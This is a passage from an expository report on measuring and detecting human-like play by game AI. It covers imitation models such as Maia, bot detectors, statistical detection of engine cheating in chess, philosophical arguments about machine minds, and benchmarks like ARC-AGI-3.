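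Log loss can detect this if the program receives the earlier moves and the test scores the second choice given the first. Even then, in a standard test, the program predicts one move and then receives the next recorded position, which came from the person's moves and the opponent's replies to them. The test therefore can't show what the program would do after its own mistake, or against an opponent who had noticed a weakness in its play.

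*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, recommends that anyone who claims a program plans also provide evidence that it looks ahead, forms a plan, and keeps to it or revises it. Rautureau notes that there are still few measures for sequences of moves.

Timing is easier to score. When players had less than 5 per cent of their time left, they averaged 1.2 seconds per move. Dziwniel and Lu's program that used the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, and the one that did not predicted 3.1. A bot that used the second prediction would move too slowly when short of time, but its move-matching accuracy would be unaffected. Dziwniel and Lu did not test either program against people, so it is unclear how much opponents would notice.

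### An attempt to measure individual style

In May 2026, *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, by Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, applied the Jensen-Shannon divergence to 16 leading chess players, including Fischer, Karpov and Kasparov. The researchers gave Maia-2 a separate embedding for each player and trained only those embeddings on the players' games. They also tested a version with an added search of 100 passes per move.

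One study compared the overall mix of a person's moves with a program's, so that it didn't need positions to repeat. It described each move by the board before and after it, used two compression methods to turn that description into a point on a flat map, and divided the map into 15 × 15 squares. The divergence measures how differently the two sets of moves are spread over the squares.

| Moves compared with the player's training games | Average move-matching accuracy | Average Jensen-Shannon divergence |
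|---|---|---|
| Original Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 trained on the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Maia-2 trained on the player, with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The player's own moves in other games | – | 0.046 |

Search made the program much worse at predicting the player's moves but brought its mix of moves closer to the player's. The researchers conclude that move matching is not enough to judge style.

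A program can have the same overall mix of moves as a person but rarely choose the same move in the same position. Suppose a person attacks in 60 of 100 positions and defends in the other 40. A program could also attack in 60, choosing all 40 positions where the person defended and only 20 where the person attacked. Its mix of attack and defence would be identical, but it would match the person in just 20 positions. A measure of the overall mix therefore can't show whether the program attacks in the same positions as the person.

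The evidence that search improved the imitation is therefore weak. Jacob and colleagues used a similar search formula with Maia, and even their least human-like setting lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, compared with 19 here. The program always played the move its search had visited most, so its loss of accuracy did not come from reproducing human variety. The researchers themselves warn that search and compression may have smoothed out differences between the distributions. Testing a version with search but no training on the player would help to show whether the gain was related to that player's style.

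The comparison between people is more convincing. Two sets of games by the same player never diverged by more than 0.069, while those by different players always diverged by at least 0.101. The measure therefore separates these 16 players, although some of the separation may come from the openings and chess theory of their eras. The program with search diverged from its target, on average, as much as the two most similar players diverged from each other.

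### What a sound report should state

Researchers who report human-likeness should first describe the human players they compared the program with, giving the platform, the dates, the players' ratings and the speed of the games. They should also state which positions they removed and what share remained, what information the program received, and whether it played its most probable move or chose at random according to its probabilities.

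Studies should report accuracy, along with log loss if the program gives probabilities, and break the results down by rating, stage of the game and remaining time. Moves from the same game are not independent, so studies should calculate the margin of error with games as the units, as Dziwniel and Lu do in their comparison with Maia-3. If a study claims that a program imitates individual players, it should score each player separately. Claims about whole games need to be tested on games the program has played itself.

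Maia-3's most probable move matched the human player's in 57.5 per cent of 515,927 positions. The positions came from Lichess blitz games played in May 2026 by people rated 1200 to 2500, excluding openings and time trouble. To interpret this match rate, readers also need a human baseline, such as how often other players of the same rating chose the same move in the same position.

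## Can software tell machine play from human play?

Software can usually recognise a machine player if it was trained on examples of that machine's play, or if the moves are too good for the person who is supposed to have made them. Programs trained to imitate people are much harder to detect. One way to build a detector is to train a network to tell people from programs using labelled recordings of both, as Devlin and colleagues did for navigation. Investigators of chess cheating instead measure how far a player exceeds the level expected for their rating.

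### A detector for a war game

Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a detector on *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, a turn-based war game in which two players command up to four soldiers each. The game's bots score ten considerations to choose an order for each soldier, such as attacking or defending a place, and then use Monte Carlo tree search to decide how to carry it out.

The researchers had records of 93,195 matches: 89,667 between two bots, 2,190 between a bot and a person, and 1,338 between two people. For each match, the network received up to 250 successive game states. Each state included six maps, showing things such as obstacles and each soldier's health, and running totals for both players, such as damage dealt, grenades used and damage done to their own side. Damage to one's own side could be a useful clue. The researchers once saw a bot win a match by shooting one of its own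 soldiers to kill the last enemy behind it, which people rarely do.

They split the matches into five parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other four. When the network labelled a player as human, it was right 87 per cent of the time (its precision), and it found 81 per cent of the human players (its recall). The headline result is an F1 score of 0.92. For one type of player, F1 combines precision P and recall R:

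F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For human players, this gives 2 × 0.87 × 0.81 / 1.68 = 0.84. The 0.92 is the average of the scores for human players and bots, so the score for bots must have been almost 1. A high score for bots is easy to reach when 96 per cent of the matches involve only bots, so the figures for human players are a better guide to how good the detector is.

An earlier model had an F1 score of only 0.58. It used 20 summary figures per match and trained on 800 matches, so the new network may have done better partly because it had far more data. Without the maps, the network's precision fell to 75 per cent but its recall only to 79 per cent, which suggests that the running totals held most of the useful information.

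Nearly all the bot examples came from matches between two bots, and the network received totals for both sides. It may therefore have learned partly what a match between two bots looks like, rather than how a single bot plays. Separate results for the 2,190 mixed matches would help settle this, but Świechowski and Ślęzak did not report them.

Świechowski and Ślęzak also hypothesize that the harder it is to create human-like programs for a game, the easier it is to tell people from programs in it. Their conclusion states the reverse, apparently by mistake. The hypothesis is plausible, because a game with many kinds of action gives a bot more ways to go wrong and a detector more to examine. But it is nearly true by definition if a game counts as hard to imitate whenever its bots are easy to recognise. A fair test would need a separate measure of difficulty, such as how many human games a standard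 imitation program needs to reach a given accuracy. Comparing published detectors would not be a fair test, as Świechowski and Ślęzak point out, because the results depend on how developers built the bots in each game.

### How investigators detect engine use in chess

A chess player who cheats with an engine is a person playing some of a machine's moves. The best-known statistical method for detecting this comes from Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who also holds the title of International Master. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, describes a model that predicts what an honest player would do:

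1. A strong engine evaluates the possible moves in each position.
2. The model converts the player's rating into a few numbers that represent skills such as strategic judgement and consistency in tactical positions.
3. It combines these numbers with the engine's evaluations to give every legal move a probability.

Regan fitted the model to in-person games from 2010 to 2019, at ratings from 1025 to 2825. If p_t is the probability that the player plays the engine's first choice on turn t, the expected number of matches is the sum of p_t over all turns. For a player who faces an obvious recapture (p = 0.95), a quiet position with several good moves (0.40) and a difficult tactic (0.15), the expected number of matches is 1.5 out of 3.

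The test then measures how far the real number of matches exceeds the expected one:

z = (actual matches − expected matches) / σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation, the typical size of the differences that chance produces. If the moves were independent, σ would be √Σ p_t(1 − p_t), but people's choices in a game are connected, so Regan corrects for that.

Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system*, expects a player rated 1400 to match the engine Stockfish on 39 of every 100 moves, a player rated 2100 on about 50 and a player rated 2800 on 61. These rates are higher than the 33 to 41 per cent that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found on Lichess, probably in part because people play more accurately in slow tournament games.

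Over 100 moves, the standard deviation is about 5, so a 2100-rated player who matches the engine 65 times is three standard deviations above the expected 50. About one honest player in 750 would score that high by chance. In Regan's system, this is only a screening result, because it compares the player with a broad average for the rating. A full test takes hours of computing per game and uses the positions the player actually faced. If many of those positions had an obvious best move, the expected number of matches might be 58 instead of 50, and 65 matches would be only about 1.4 standard deviations above it. Regan reports that players with screening scores this high often turn out to be completely normal.

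Vladimir Kramnik was accused of using a chess engine during the 2006 world championship. According to ChessBase, more than 80 per cent of his moves in one game matched the choices of the best engine of the time. Regan confirmed the figure but found that many of the moves were forced, and that the rate was quite normal once those were excluded.

Counting matches with an engine's moves treats a slightly inferior move and a terrible one alike, so Regan's method also measures how much value a player's moves lose. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* calculates the expected loss by multiplying the loss from each possible move by that move's probability and adding the results. An honest player's actual loss should be close to this figure, while an engine user's should be much smaller.

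### Why an unlikely result is not proof

Suppose that 1 per cent of players use an engine, and a test catches all of them but also flags 1 per cent of honest players. Among 10,000 players, it flags the 100 engine users and 99 of the 9,900 honest players. About half the players it flags are honest, even though it classifies 99 per cent of players correctly.

The share of flagged players who are honest depends heavily on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 players cheat in person, compared with 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 online. The table shows this share, assuming that the test catches every engine user.

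| Honest players flagged | If 1 in 50 players cheats | If 1 in 100 cheats | If 1 in 10,000 cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 750 (z = 3) | 6% | 12% | 93% |
| 1 in 32,000 (z = 4) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 1 in 3.5 million (z = 5) | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0.3% |

At z = 4, almost everyone flagged online would be an engine user, but about a quarter of those flagged in person would be honest. This helps explain why Regan's system requires a z of about 5 to judge an in-person player on statistics alone, but only 2.5 with other evidence, such as something found at the venue. A real test also misses some engine users, so the honest share would be higher than in the table.

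The mix of players can also vary within a single website. The official bots and flagged accounts that Carlson removed from the Lichess data were common at the highest ratings but almost absent at club level. A detector would therefore be applied to very different populations at different levels. This doesn't show how common cheating is, because many of the removed accounts may have been openly labelled bots.

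Testing many people also produces some unlikely results by chance. Regan puts the number of player entries in prize-giving FIDE events at nearly 100,000 a year, so about three entries a year should reach a z-score of 4 even if nobody cheats.

### A dispute over a winning streak

In November 2023, Kramnik publicly questioned a run in which the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points in 46 online games. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, estimated from the players' ratings that Nakamura should win about 89 per cent of such games, and that the chance of 45 wins in 46 was 2.9 per cent. They warn against treating that 2.9 per cent as the chance that Nakamura was innocent, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. If 1 in 10,000 players cheats, and a cheat would certainly produce such a streak, the probability of innocence is still 99.65 per cent, or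 93.5 per cent if 1 in 500 cheats.

The same calculation gives only 58 per cent with Regan's highest estimate for online chess, 1 in 50. But it treats the 46 games as if someone had chosen them in advance, and Nakamura objected that Kramnik had picked them from more than 3,500. A set of 3,500 games contains 76 separate runs of 46. If all the opponents were similarly weaker, the chance of at least one run with 45 or more wins would be over 90 per cent. Maharaj and colleagues reject the objection, arguing that the way someone gathers data should not affect the conclusions drawn from them. That principle covers decisions such as when to stop collecting games, but not the choice to report only the most striking ones. The best run in 3,500 games is very weak evidence of cheating, whichever estimate of the cheating rate is right.

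In July 2026, the ruling in FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) banned Kramnik from official chess for two years, with the second year suspended, over his public statements about several players. Experts who reviewed his statistics, including Regan, found Nakamura's streaks normal and said that accuracy scores and performance ratings were unreliable as proof of misconduct. Kramnik denied having accused anyone and said he was asking for investigations. The judges did not accept that the experts had proved his method unreliable, because he had never fully disclosed it. A majority still found it reckless to raise public suspicions about named players using a method nobody had validated. The ruling was open to appeal.

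### What chess platforms disclose

Chess websites have information that a record of moves lacks. Chess.com says in *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* that its software combines more than 100 factors, including players' behaviour and account data, and makes about 85 per cent of account closures without human review. The company keeps most of the details secret. Popular Science's *Chess.com investigation finds that teen grandmaster 'likely cheated'* reports that Chess.com's 2022 investigation considered how long the grandmaster took over moves of a given difficulty and how often he opened other browser windows.

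Timing helps reveal machine play because a player who takes seven seconds over both an obvious recapture and a deep sacrifice looks odd, even if a person might find either move. As of 2024, Regan's model did not use timing, because many in-person games have no record of move times.

The 2022 investigation concerned the grandmaster Hans Niemann, who had admitted to some cheating online. Doggers reports in *Niemann Has Likely Cheated In More Than 100 Online Chess Games* that Chess.com found more extensive cheating than he had admitted, and that Regan agreed. Chess.com found no clear evidence that he had cheated in person, but it had designed its tools for fast online games and, according to Deseret News (2022), had no move times for his in-person games. Regan's own test put Niemann's recent in-person play within the expected range for his rating, according to Time.

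Chess.com closed about 314,000 accounts in the first three months of 2025, and its *Fair Play Update* (2026) reports 130,000 closures in March 2026. It granted roughly 56 of about 28,000 appeals in early 2025, or 0.2 per cent. That rate doesn't measure how many closures were mistakes, because most people whose accounts were closed did not appeal and Chess.com decided the appeals itself. The company says it accepts a small number of false positives because a stricter standard would let tens of thousands of cheats continue, but it doesn't publish an estimate of how many honest players it bans.

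### Using the order of the moves

Totals such as the number of moves that match an engine's choice discard the order of events in a game. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) propose a test that uses this order. It tracks the difficulty of each position and the quality of the player's move, and measures whether changes in one tend to follow changes in the other. People generally play worse as positions get harder, so a player whose accuracy repeatedly rises just after the position becomes difficult is suspicious, even if their average accuracy is normal.

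The test also allows for repeated checking. If an investigator tests an honest player after each of nine rounds, with a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach almost 9 per cent. Turk and Polson instead keep a running score whose expected value for an honest player is at most 1. Ville's inequality implies that this score has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100, however often the investigator checks it.

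In simulations, the test detected 98 per cent of blatant cheating but almost none of the subtlest kind. The simulated players followed the researchers' assumptions about how honest and assisted play differ, so the results don't show how well the test would work on real games.

### Identifying a particular person

Chess players can be identified from their moves. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, call this task behavioural stylometry, after the study of writing style. They trained a network on 63.7 million Lichess games by 16,181 players. The network converts each game into a list of 512 numbers, and is trained to make lists from the same player's games more similar to each other than to lists from other players' games. Averaging the lists from a player's games gives a profile of that player.

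To identify an unknown player, the network compares a profile from 100 of their games with the profiles of known candidates, each based on another 100 games, and picks the closest.

| Candidates | Part of the game used | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 2,844 active Lichess players | Whole game | 98% |
| 2,844 active Lichess players | Move 15 onwards | 86% |
| 41,184 Lichess players | Move 15 onwards | 54% |
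| 2,157 top-ranked online players | Move 15 onwards | 31% |

Random guessing among 2,844 candidates would be right about 0.04 per cent of the time. The network did just as well on players whose games it had not trained on. Openings were very distinctive, and a simple method that compared only five early moves per game identified 93 per cent of players. Leaving out the first 14 moves did not completely remove the opening's influence, because the opening shapes later positions. Profiles built from later moves still grouped top players by their favourite first move.

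This sets a harder test for an imitation program. Maia can pass as some person of about the right strength in a single game, but to pass as a particular person, it would have to reproduce that person's habits over many games. A small, steady difference that nobody would notice in one game becomes clear with enough data. Suppose the person plays a certain kind of move 60 per cent of the time when it is available, and the program plays it 50 per cent of the time. After 100 opportunities, the difference is about two standard deviations and could be chance, but after 400 it is about four.

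Current programs probably still have many such differences. Maia4All showed that training on an individual improves predictions of that person's moves only slightly, and Carlson found that adding a personal profile to Matilda improved its log loss by 0.41 per cent overall. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* describes imitating specific champions as an open challenge.

No published study appears to have used stylometry to check a program trained to imitate one person. The method would also need to change, because it always names the closest candidate and so could identify the program as the right person even if the match were poor. A useful test would set a limit on how far a new set of games may be from the person's known profile, based on how much that person's own games vary.

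### Why imitation is harder to detect than strength

The test detects play stronger than a player's rating predicts. A 2100-rated player who always chose the testing engine's first move would match it 100 times in 100 moves instead of the expected 50, giving a z of about 10, which honest play could not plausibly explain. A good imitation program set to the same rating should match the engine about 50 times, as the people it learned from do, so its z would be close to 0.

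A detector for imitation programs has to use other signs, such as unnatural timing or errors that people of that strength rarely make. It can learn these signs from examples, but they may be specific to one program. The war-game detector was trained on only one bot design, so its results don't show whether it would detect another developer's bot, or one trained on human matches. Researchers could find out by training a detector on several programs and testing it on a different one.

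A change in the human players can reduce accuracy just as much. The stylometry network identified 86 per cent of amateurs but only 31 per cent of top players, even though it had fewer top players to choose from. It had trained only on amateurs, and half the top players came from a different website.

Świechowski and Ślęzak suggest that developers use a detector to improve their bots, and retrain the detector whenever it misclassifies a bot as human. After each round, the detector's earlier accuracy figure would be out of date, because it would apply to bots the developers had already replaced.

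## What does human-like or inhuman play show about a machine's mind?

A game record is good evidence of what a program can do in that game, but weak evidence of how it does it. Some people take human-like play as a sign of human-like thinking, inhuman play as a sign that a machine doesn't think at all, or superhuman play as a sign of general intelligence. Each inference needs a premise that game results alone can't establish.

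### From human-like moves to human-like thinking

The argument that a program with human-like play thinks like a person has three premises:

- The program chooses the moves that people choose, mistakes included.
- People arrive at those moves by thinking in a particular way.
- No very different process would produce the same moves.

Maia nearly meets the argument's requirement that a program's moves be human-like, since players in Eisma and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell it from a person. Psychologists also know something about how people choose moves. The weak point is the claim that no very different process could produce such moves.

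In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block attacked the claim that a machine is intelligent if it behaves intelligently. He imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the words exchanged so far and returns the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, but all the intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view known as psychologism.

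A chess version would store one grandmaster's reply to every possible sequence of opposing moves. If the opponent has about 35 legal moves on each of 40 turns, the table needs about 35^40, or 6 × 10^61, entries, far more than the roughly 10^50 atoms in the Earth. Endgame tablebases are a small version that does exist. They list the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion positions. A program that consults them plays those endings perfectly without calculating anything during the game.

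One reply to Block is that a full lookup table could never exist, so a real program that plays well in new positions must be doing something more general. This is true of Maia-3, which handles positions that were not in its training games. But a program can generalise from examples in many ways, and ruling out a lookup table doesn't show that Maia-3 generalises the way humans do.

Functionalists hold instead that having a mind depends on how a system's states affect one another and its behaviour, not on what the system is made of. Block describes functionalists who would still call a friend intelligent after finding that the friend's head was full of little people doing the work. These functionalists think inner differences don't matter if they never affect actual or potential behaviour. But Maia and a human chess player differ in potential behaviour. A club player will often find a better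 move in ten minutes than in ten seconds, while extra time doesn't change Maia's choice. A functionalist can therefore deny that Maia thinks as chess players do, even if it chooses similar moves in ordinary blitz games.

Maia may look ahead to some extent even though it plays without search. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's network, also without search, and found that it represented moves further along the line it was about to play. In positions with one clear best line, a simple formula applied to the network's internal values predicted the best move two turns ahead 92 per cent of the time. Maia has a similar kind of network, but researchers would have to examine its internal values in the same way to find out whether it looks ahead, because they can't tell from its moves.

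### The Chinese Room

In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to pass out answers that seem fluent. Since the person understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Similarly, someone could work through the written rules of Turing's paper machine and produce reasonable chess moves without knowing what a rook is.

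The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, rules and notes, and not the person alone, just as no single brain cell understands chess. Searle responded that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work mentally. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say the memorised program might understand things that the person carrying it out does not. Better or more human-like play would not resolve this dispute, because both sides already grant that the answers are perfect.

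Another answer to the Chinese Room, the robot reply, gives the program cameras and limbs so that its symbols connect to real things. This connection matters much more for Chinese, where the character for "rain" refers to something outside the language, than for chess, where the rules almost completely determine what a rook is. A program that tracks what a rook attacks and when to give it up therefore has much of what there is to understand about rooks. This makes the Chinese Room a weaker objection to the claim that a program understands chess than to the claim that it understands Chinese, but no weaker against the claim that the program has conscious experiences while playing.

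Stevan Harnad's *Other Bodies, Other Minds* defends judging machines by behaviour. Suppose you could write to a machine about anything, for as long as you liked, without ever suspecting that it wasn't a person. Harnad considers it arbitrary to deny that it understands merely because someone then tells you it is a computer, since people have no direct access to one another's minds either. The argument is strong for unlimited conversation, but a few games of chess test a much narrower range of abilities. People who doubt that Maia thinks like a chess player can also point to how it works, which is better evidence than the mere fact that it is a computer.

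### Measuring how far people plan

A player's moves can support a conclusion about how the player thinks when researchers have a precise model of that thinking and test that model on other evidence. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues did this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), using a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is simple enough to model but has about 10^16 possible positions, so nobody can plan it to the end from the start.

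Their model scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap beside them. It explores the most promising line first and discards moves that look much worse. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as people do. The researchers adjusted the model until its choices fitted a player's moves as closely as possible, then used the number of moves the fitted model looked ahead as their estimate of the player's planning depth.

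The data included laboratory games and more than 10 million games by about 1.2 million users of a mobile app. Stronger players planned further ahead in both. The 1946 chess study found hardly any difference in planning depth between strong players and experts, but it compared only good players and relied on what they said while thinking. The newer study also included beginners and estimated depth from players' choices. The model also predicted how long people took to move and where they looked, although the researchers had not fitted it to either.

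Those extra predictions are essential because moves alone can suggest planning that isn't happening. Suppose someone trained a Maia-like network on the app's games and fitted the planning model to the network's moves. Because the network copies people who plan, the fitted planning depth would be roughly human even if the network never looked ahead. Timing would distinguish the two, since people take longer when a position requires more planning, while a network that runs once per move takes the same time in every position.

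### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Researchers can examine a program's inner workings more directly than a person's. Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero in their 2022 paper *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. They chose concepts that ordinary software can calculate, such as king safety. Many came from the hand-written scoring rules of an older version of the chess engine Stockfish. They ran about 100,000 positions from human games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the values in each layer. For each concept, they looked for a simple weighted sum of those values that would predict it in new positions. They repeated this for many stages of training.

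AlphaZero learned only from the rules and its own games, yet many human chess concepts became easy to predict as training progressed. The values it assigned to the pieces were also close to those in chess books. But it developed this knowledge differently from humans. Openings in recorded human games became more varied over the centuries, while AlphaZero tried many first moves early in training and later settled on a few.

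A weighted sum of the board input is enough to calculate the balance of pieces, so finding that balance inside AlphaZero's network shows little. Finding threats or king safety there shows more, because these depend on how the pieces relate to each other. Even then, the method shows only that the information is present, not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. To show that, researchers would have to change the relevant values inside the network and check whether the move changes as expected.

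In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They compared lines AlphaZero chose with lines it searched but did not choose, and looked for patterns in the network's activations that consistently separated the two. They kept a pattern only if AlphaZero's games expressed it better than human games did, and if training a weaker version of AlphaZero on a few examples of it helped that version choose better moves in new positions.

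Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. With only four players and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from practice with this kind of puzzle. Still, the result makes it likely that some of AlphaZero's strange moves have reasons people can learn.

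### From inhuman moves to no thinking at all

If strange moves can have learnable reasons, they can't show that a program isn't thinking. They could show this only if everything that thinks played roughly as people do. Turing questioned a similar assumption in 1950. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate, and that machines might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He considered this a strong objection to his test, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine managed to pass anyway.

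Turing suggested that a machine should deliberately make arithmetic mistakes to pass his test, because an interrogator could otherwise expose it with a few sums. Those mistakes would make the machine seem more human without improving its thinking. Similarly, weakening Stockfish enough to fool a club player doesn't make it think.

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) agrees with Turing that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but disagrees that someone would soon build one. He objects that the test detects human intelligence rather than intelligence in general. He compares it to a test for flight on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders watch a seagull and a candidate on two radar screens, and the candidate passes only if they can never tell which is which. Aeroplanes and bats would fail this test, although both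 fly.

French thought that an interrogator could always expose a machine with questions about associations that people form without noticing. For example, the interrogator could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. People give similar answers because they have heard similar words and eaten similar breakfasts. French concluded that nobody could repair the Turing test to measure intelligence in general, because human thinking depends on these associations and on having a human body. He suggested looking instead at abilities such as generalising, making analogies and learning. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he added that a harder test was unnecessary because the original was already too hard for anything but a near-copy of a person.

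French's distinction between human intelligence and intelligence has held up better than his prediction. Language models have absorbed many human associations from text without living a human life. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which interrogators questioned a person and a model side by side for 15 minutes and correctly identified GPT-5, which was instructed to play a particular character, as the machine in only 41 per cent of games. Temtsin and colleagues then ran their own test without a time limit, using the much older GPT-4-Turbo, and only one of 37 interrogators got it wrong.

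The models and instructions differed, so these results can't show how much the time limit mattered. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, kept the model the same and changed the test. In the simple version, people chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the harder version, they had five minutes with a person and a model side by side, and earned a bonus for telling them apart. A model that passed the simple version failed the harder one, so whether a machine passes depends partly on how the test is designed.

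In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it shows under particular conditions. Someone who speaks perfect English may still stumble over words when tired. Firestone's examples come mostly from vision. In one, a network confidently labels an image a peacock, though people see only a meaningless pattern. But when researchers asked people to guess which labels the network had given to such images, people often guessed correctly. The original comparison had made people and machines look more different than they were because it gave them different tasks.

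Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, or adapting the task to each so that it tests the same ability. Canaan and colleagues' dimensions of fairness serve a similar purpose, but they concern who deserves to win, while Firestone asks what a failure reveals about a system's knowledge. KataGo's losses to the ring attack probably reflect a gap in competence, because neither far more search nor extra training removed them. They are evidence against the claim that KataGo understands captures as people do, but they don't show that it has no understanding of Go, just as falling for an optical illusion doesn't show that a person can't see.

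### From winning to general intelligence

A program can play a game at a superhuman level without having general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing except play chess. Superhuman play can seem to show general intelligence because people who excel at chess have usually relied on abilities that help elsewhere, such as concentration and learning from mistakes. Extending this inference to a program requires assuming that nothing could win without those abilities.

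AlphaZero is more general, since the same learning method produced strong players of chess, shogi and Go. But Plaat points out that people still had to design how the network would take in each game's positions and output its moves. Each game also needed its own separately trained network. The generality therefore lies in the learning method and the people who adapt it, not in the trained player, which can't use what it learned about Go to play chess.

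*Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* reports on research that found a category of games, some very simple, on which AlphaGo's training method fails. The classic example is Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Perfect play in Nim requires only a short rule. The player writes the size of each heap in binary, one above the other, and counts the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move is losing. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single 1. The player to move should take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101, with an even number of 1s in every column. A child could apply this rule to heaps of any size with a pencil. The rule is hard for a network to learn from examples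 because a difference of one counter in any heap can reverse the result, so nearly identical positions can have opposite values.

### Playing games it has never seen

A better test of general intelligence is whether a program can learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person. Togelius and colleagues argued in 2026 that AI was far from passing it. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their reasons. Programs that learn by trial and error become expert only at the exact game they practised, and moving things around on the screen can ruin their play. Programs that search need a fast, accurate simulation of the game, which few video games provide. Language models are trained on a lot of text about games but on little actual play.

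Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the researchers' prediction of "almost certain failure" for a language model in a game it has not seen. They propose a test in which a program would have to play and win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on them, in about the time a person would need.

A smaller version of that test supported them. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build simplified versions of 100 popular games, which people checked and improved. Each of 106 people played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven AI models played all 100, with the game pausing every second while the model chose its next actions. By the researchers' average, the best model scored 8.5 per cent of the typical human result.

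That figure depends on how Ying and colleagues averaged the scores. They set the median human score in each game to 100, raised any model score below 1 to 1, and took the geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. A model that made no progress in 35 of 100 games and reached 30 per cent of the human score in the other 65 would average 30^0.65, or about 9 per cent. The models made almost no progress in 30 to 40 per cent of the games, and usually scored 10 to 30 per cent of the human level in the rest. They did worst in games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaved.

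All seven models are now old, and scores on another test, ARC-AGI-3, rose sharply during 2026. The test consists of turn-based puzzle games played on a grid of coloured squares. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a program needs with the number people needed on their first attempt. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the best verified score at 0.51 per cent when the test appeared in March. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 per cent in July, GPT-6 reached 99.95 per cent in September and GPT-6.2 reached 100 per cent in November. Google's and Anthropic's best models also passed 97 per cent that autumn.

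ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage. But the result depended heavily on whether the model could keep its earlier reasoning or only the notes it had written, as the table shows. The table also includes a result for GPT-5.6 from Zeng and colleagues, who had the model write a small program describing how each game worked, check it against what happened, and use it to plan.

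| Model and games | Standard conditions | With extra support | Type of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning effort, unpublished games | 62.7% | 98.6% | Keeps its earlier reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort, unpublished games | 17.5% | 98.0% | Keeps its earlier reasoning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 95.4% | Writes and tests a program of the game |

In Firestone's terms, the standard conditions hid much of the models' competence. A person who had to forget their own reasoning after every move would also play badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game where no leading model got past the first level under the official conditions. GPT-5.6 solved all six levels when its earlier reasoning was available. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2's perfect score also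 relied on a special setup.

Zeng and colleagues told the model how to approach the games, and they reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better score. This makes their results harder to interpret, because some of the credit belongs to the people who designed the procedure. An evaluator has to decide whether a claim is about the model alone or about the model together with its tools, which is a practical question similar to the one behind the systems reply.

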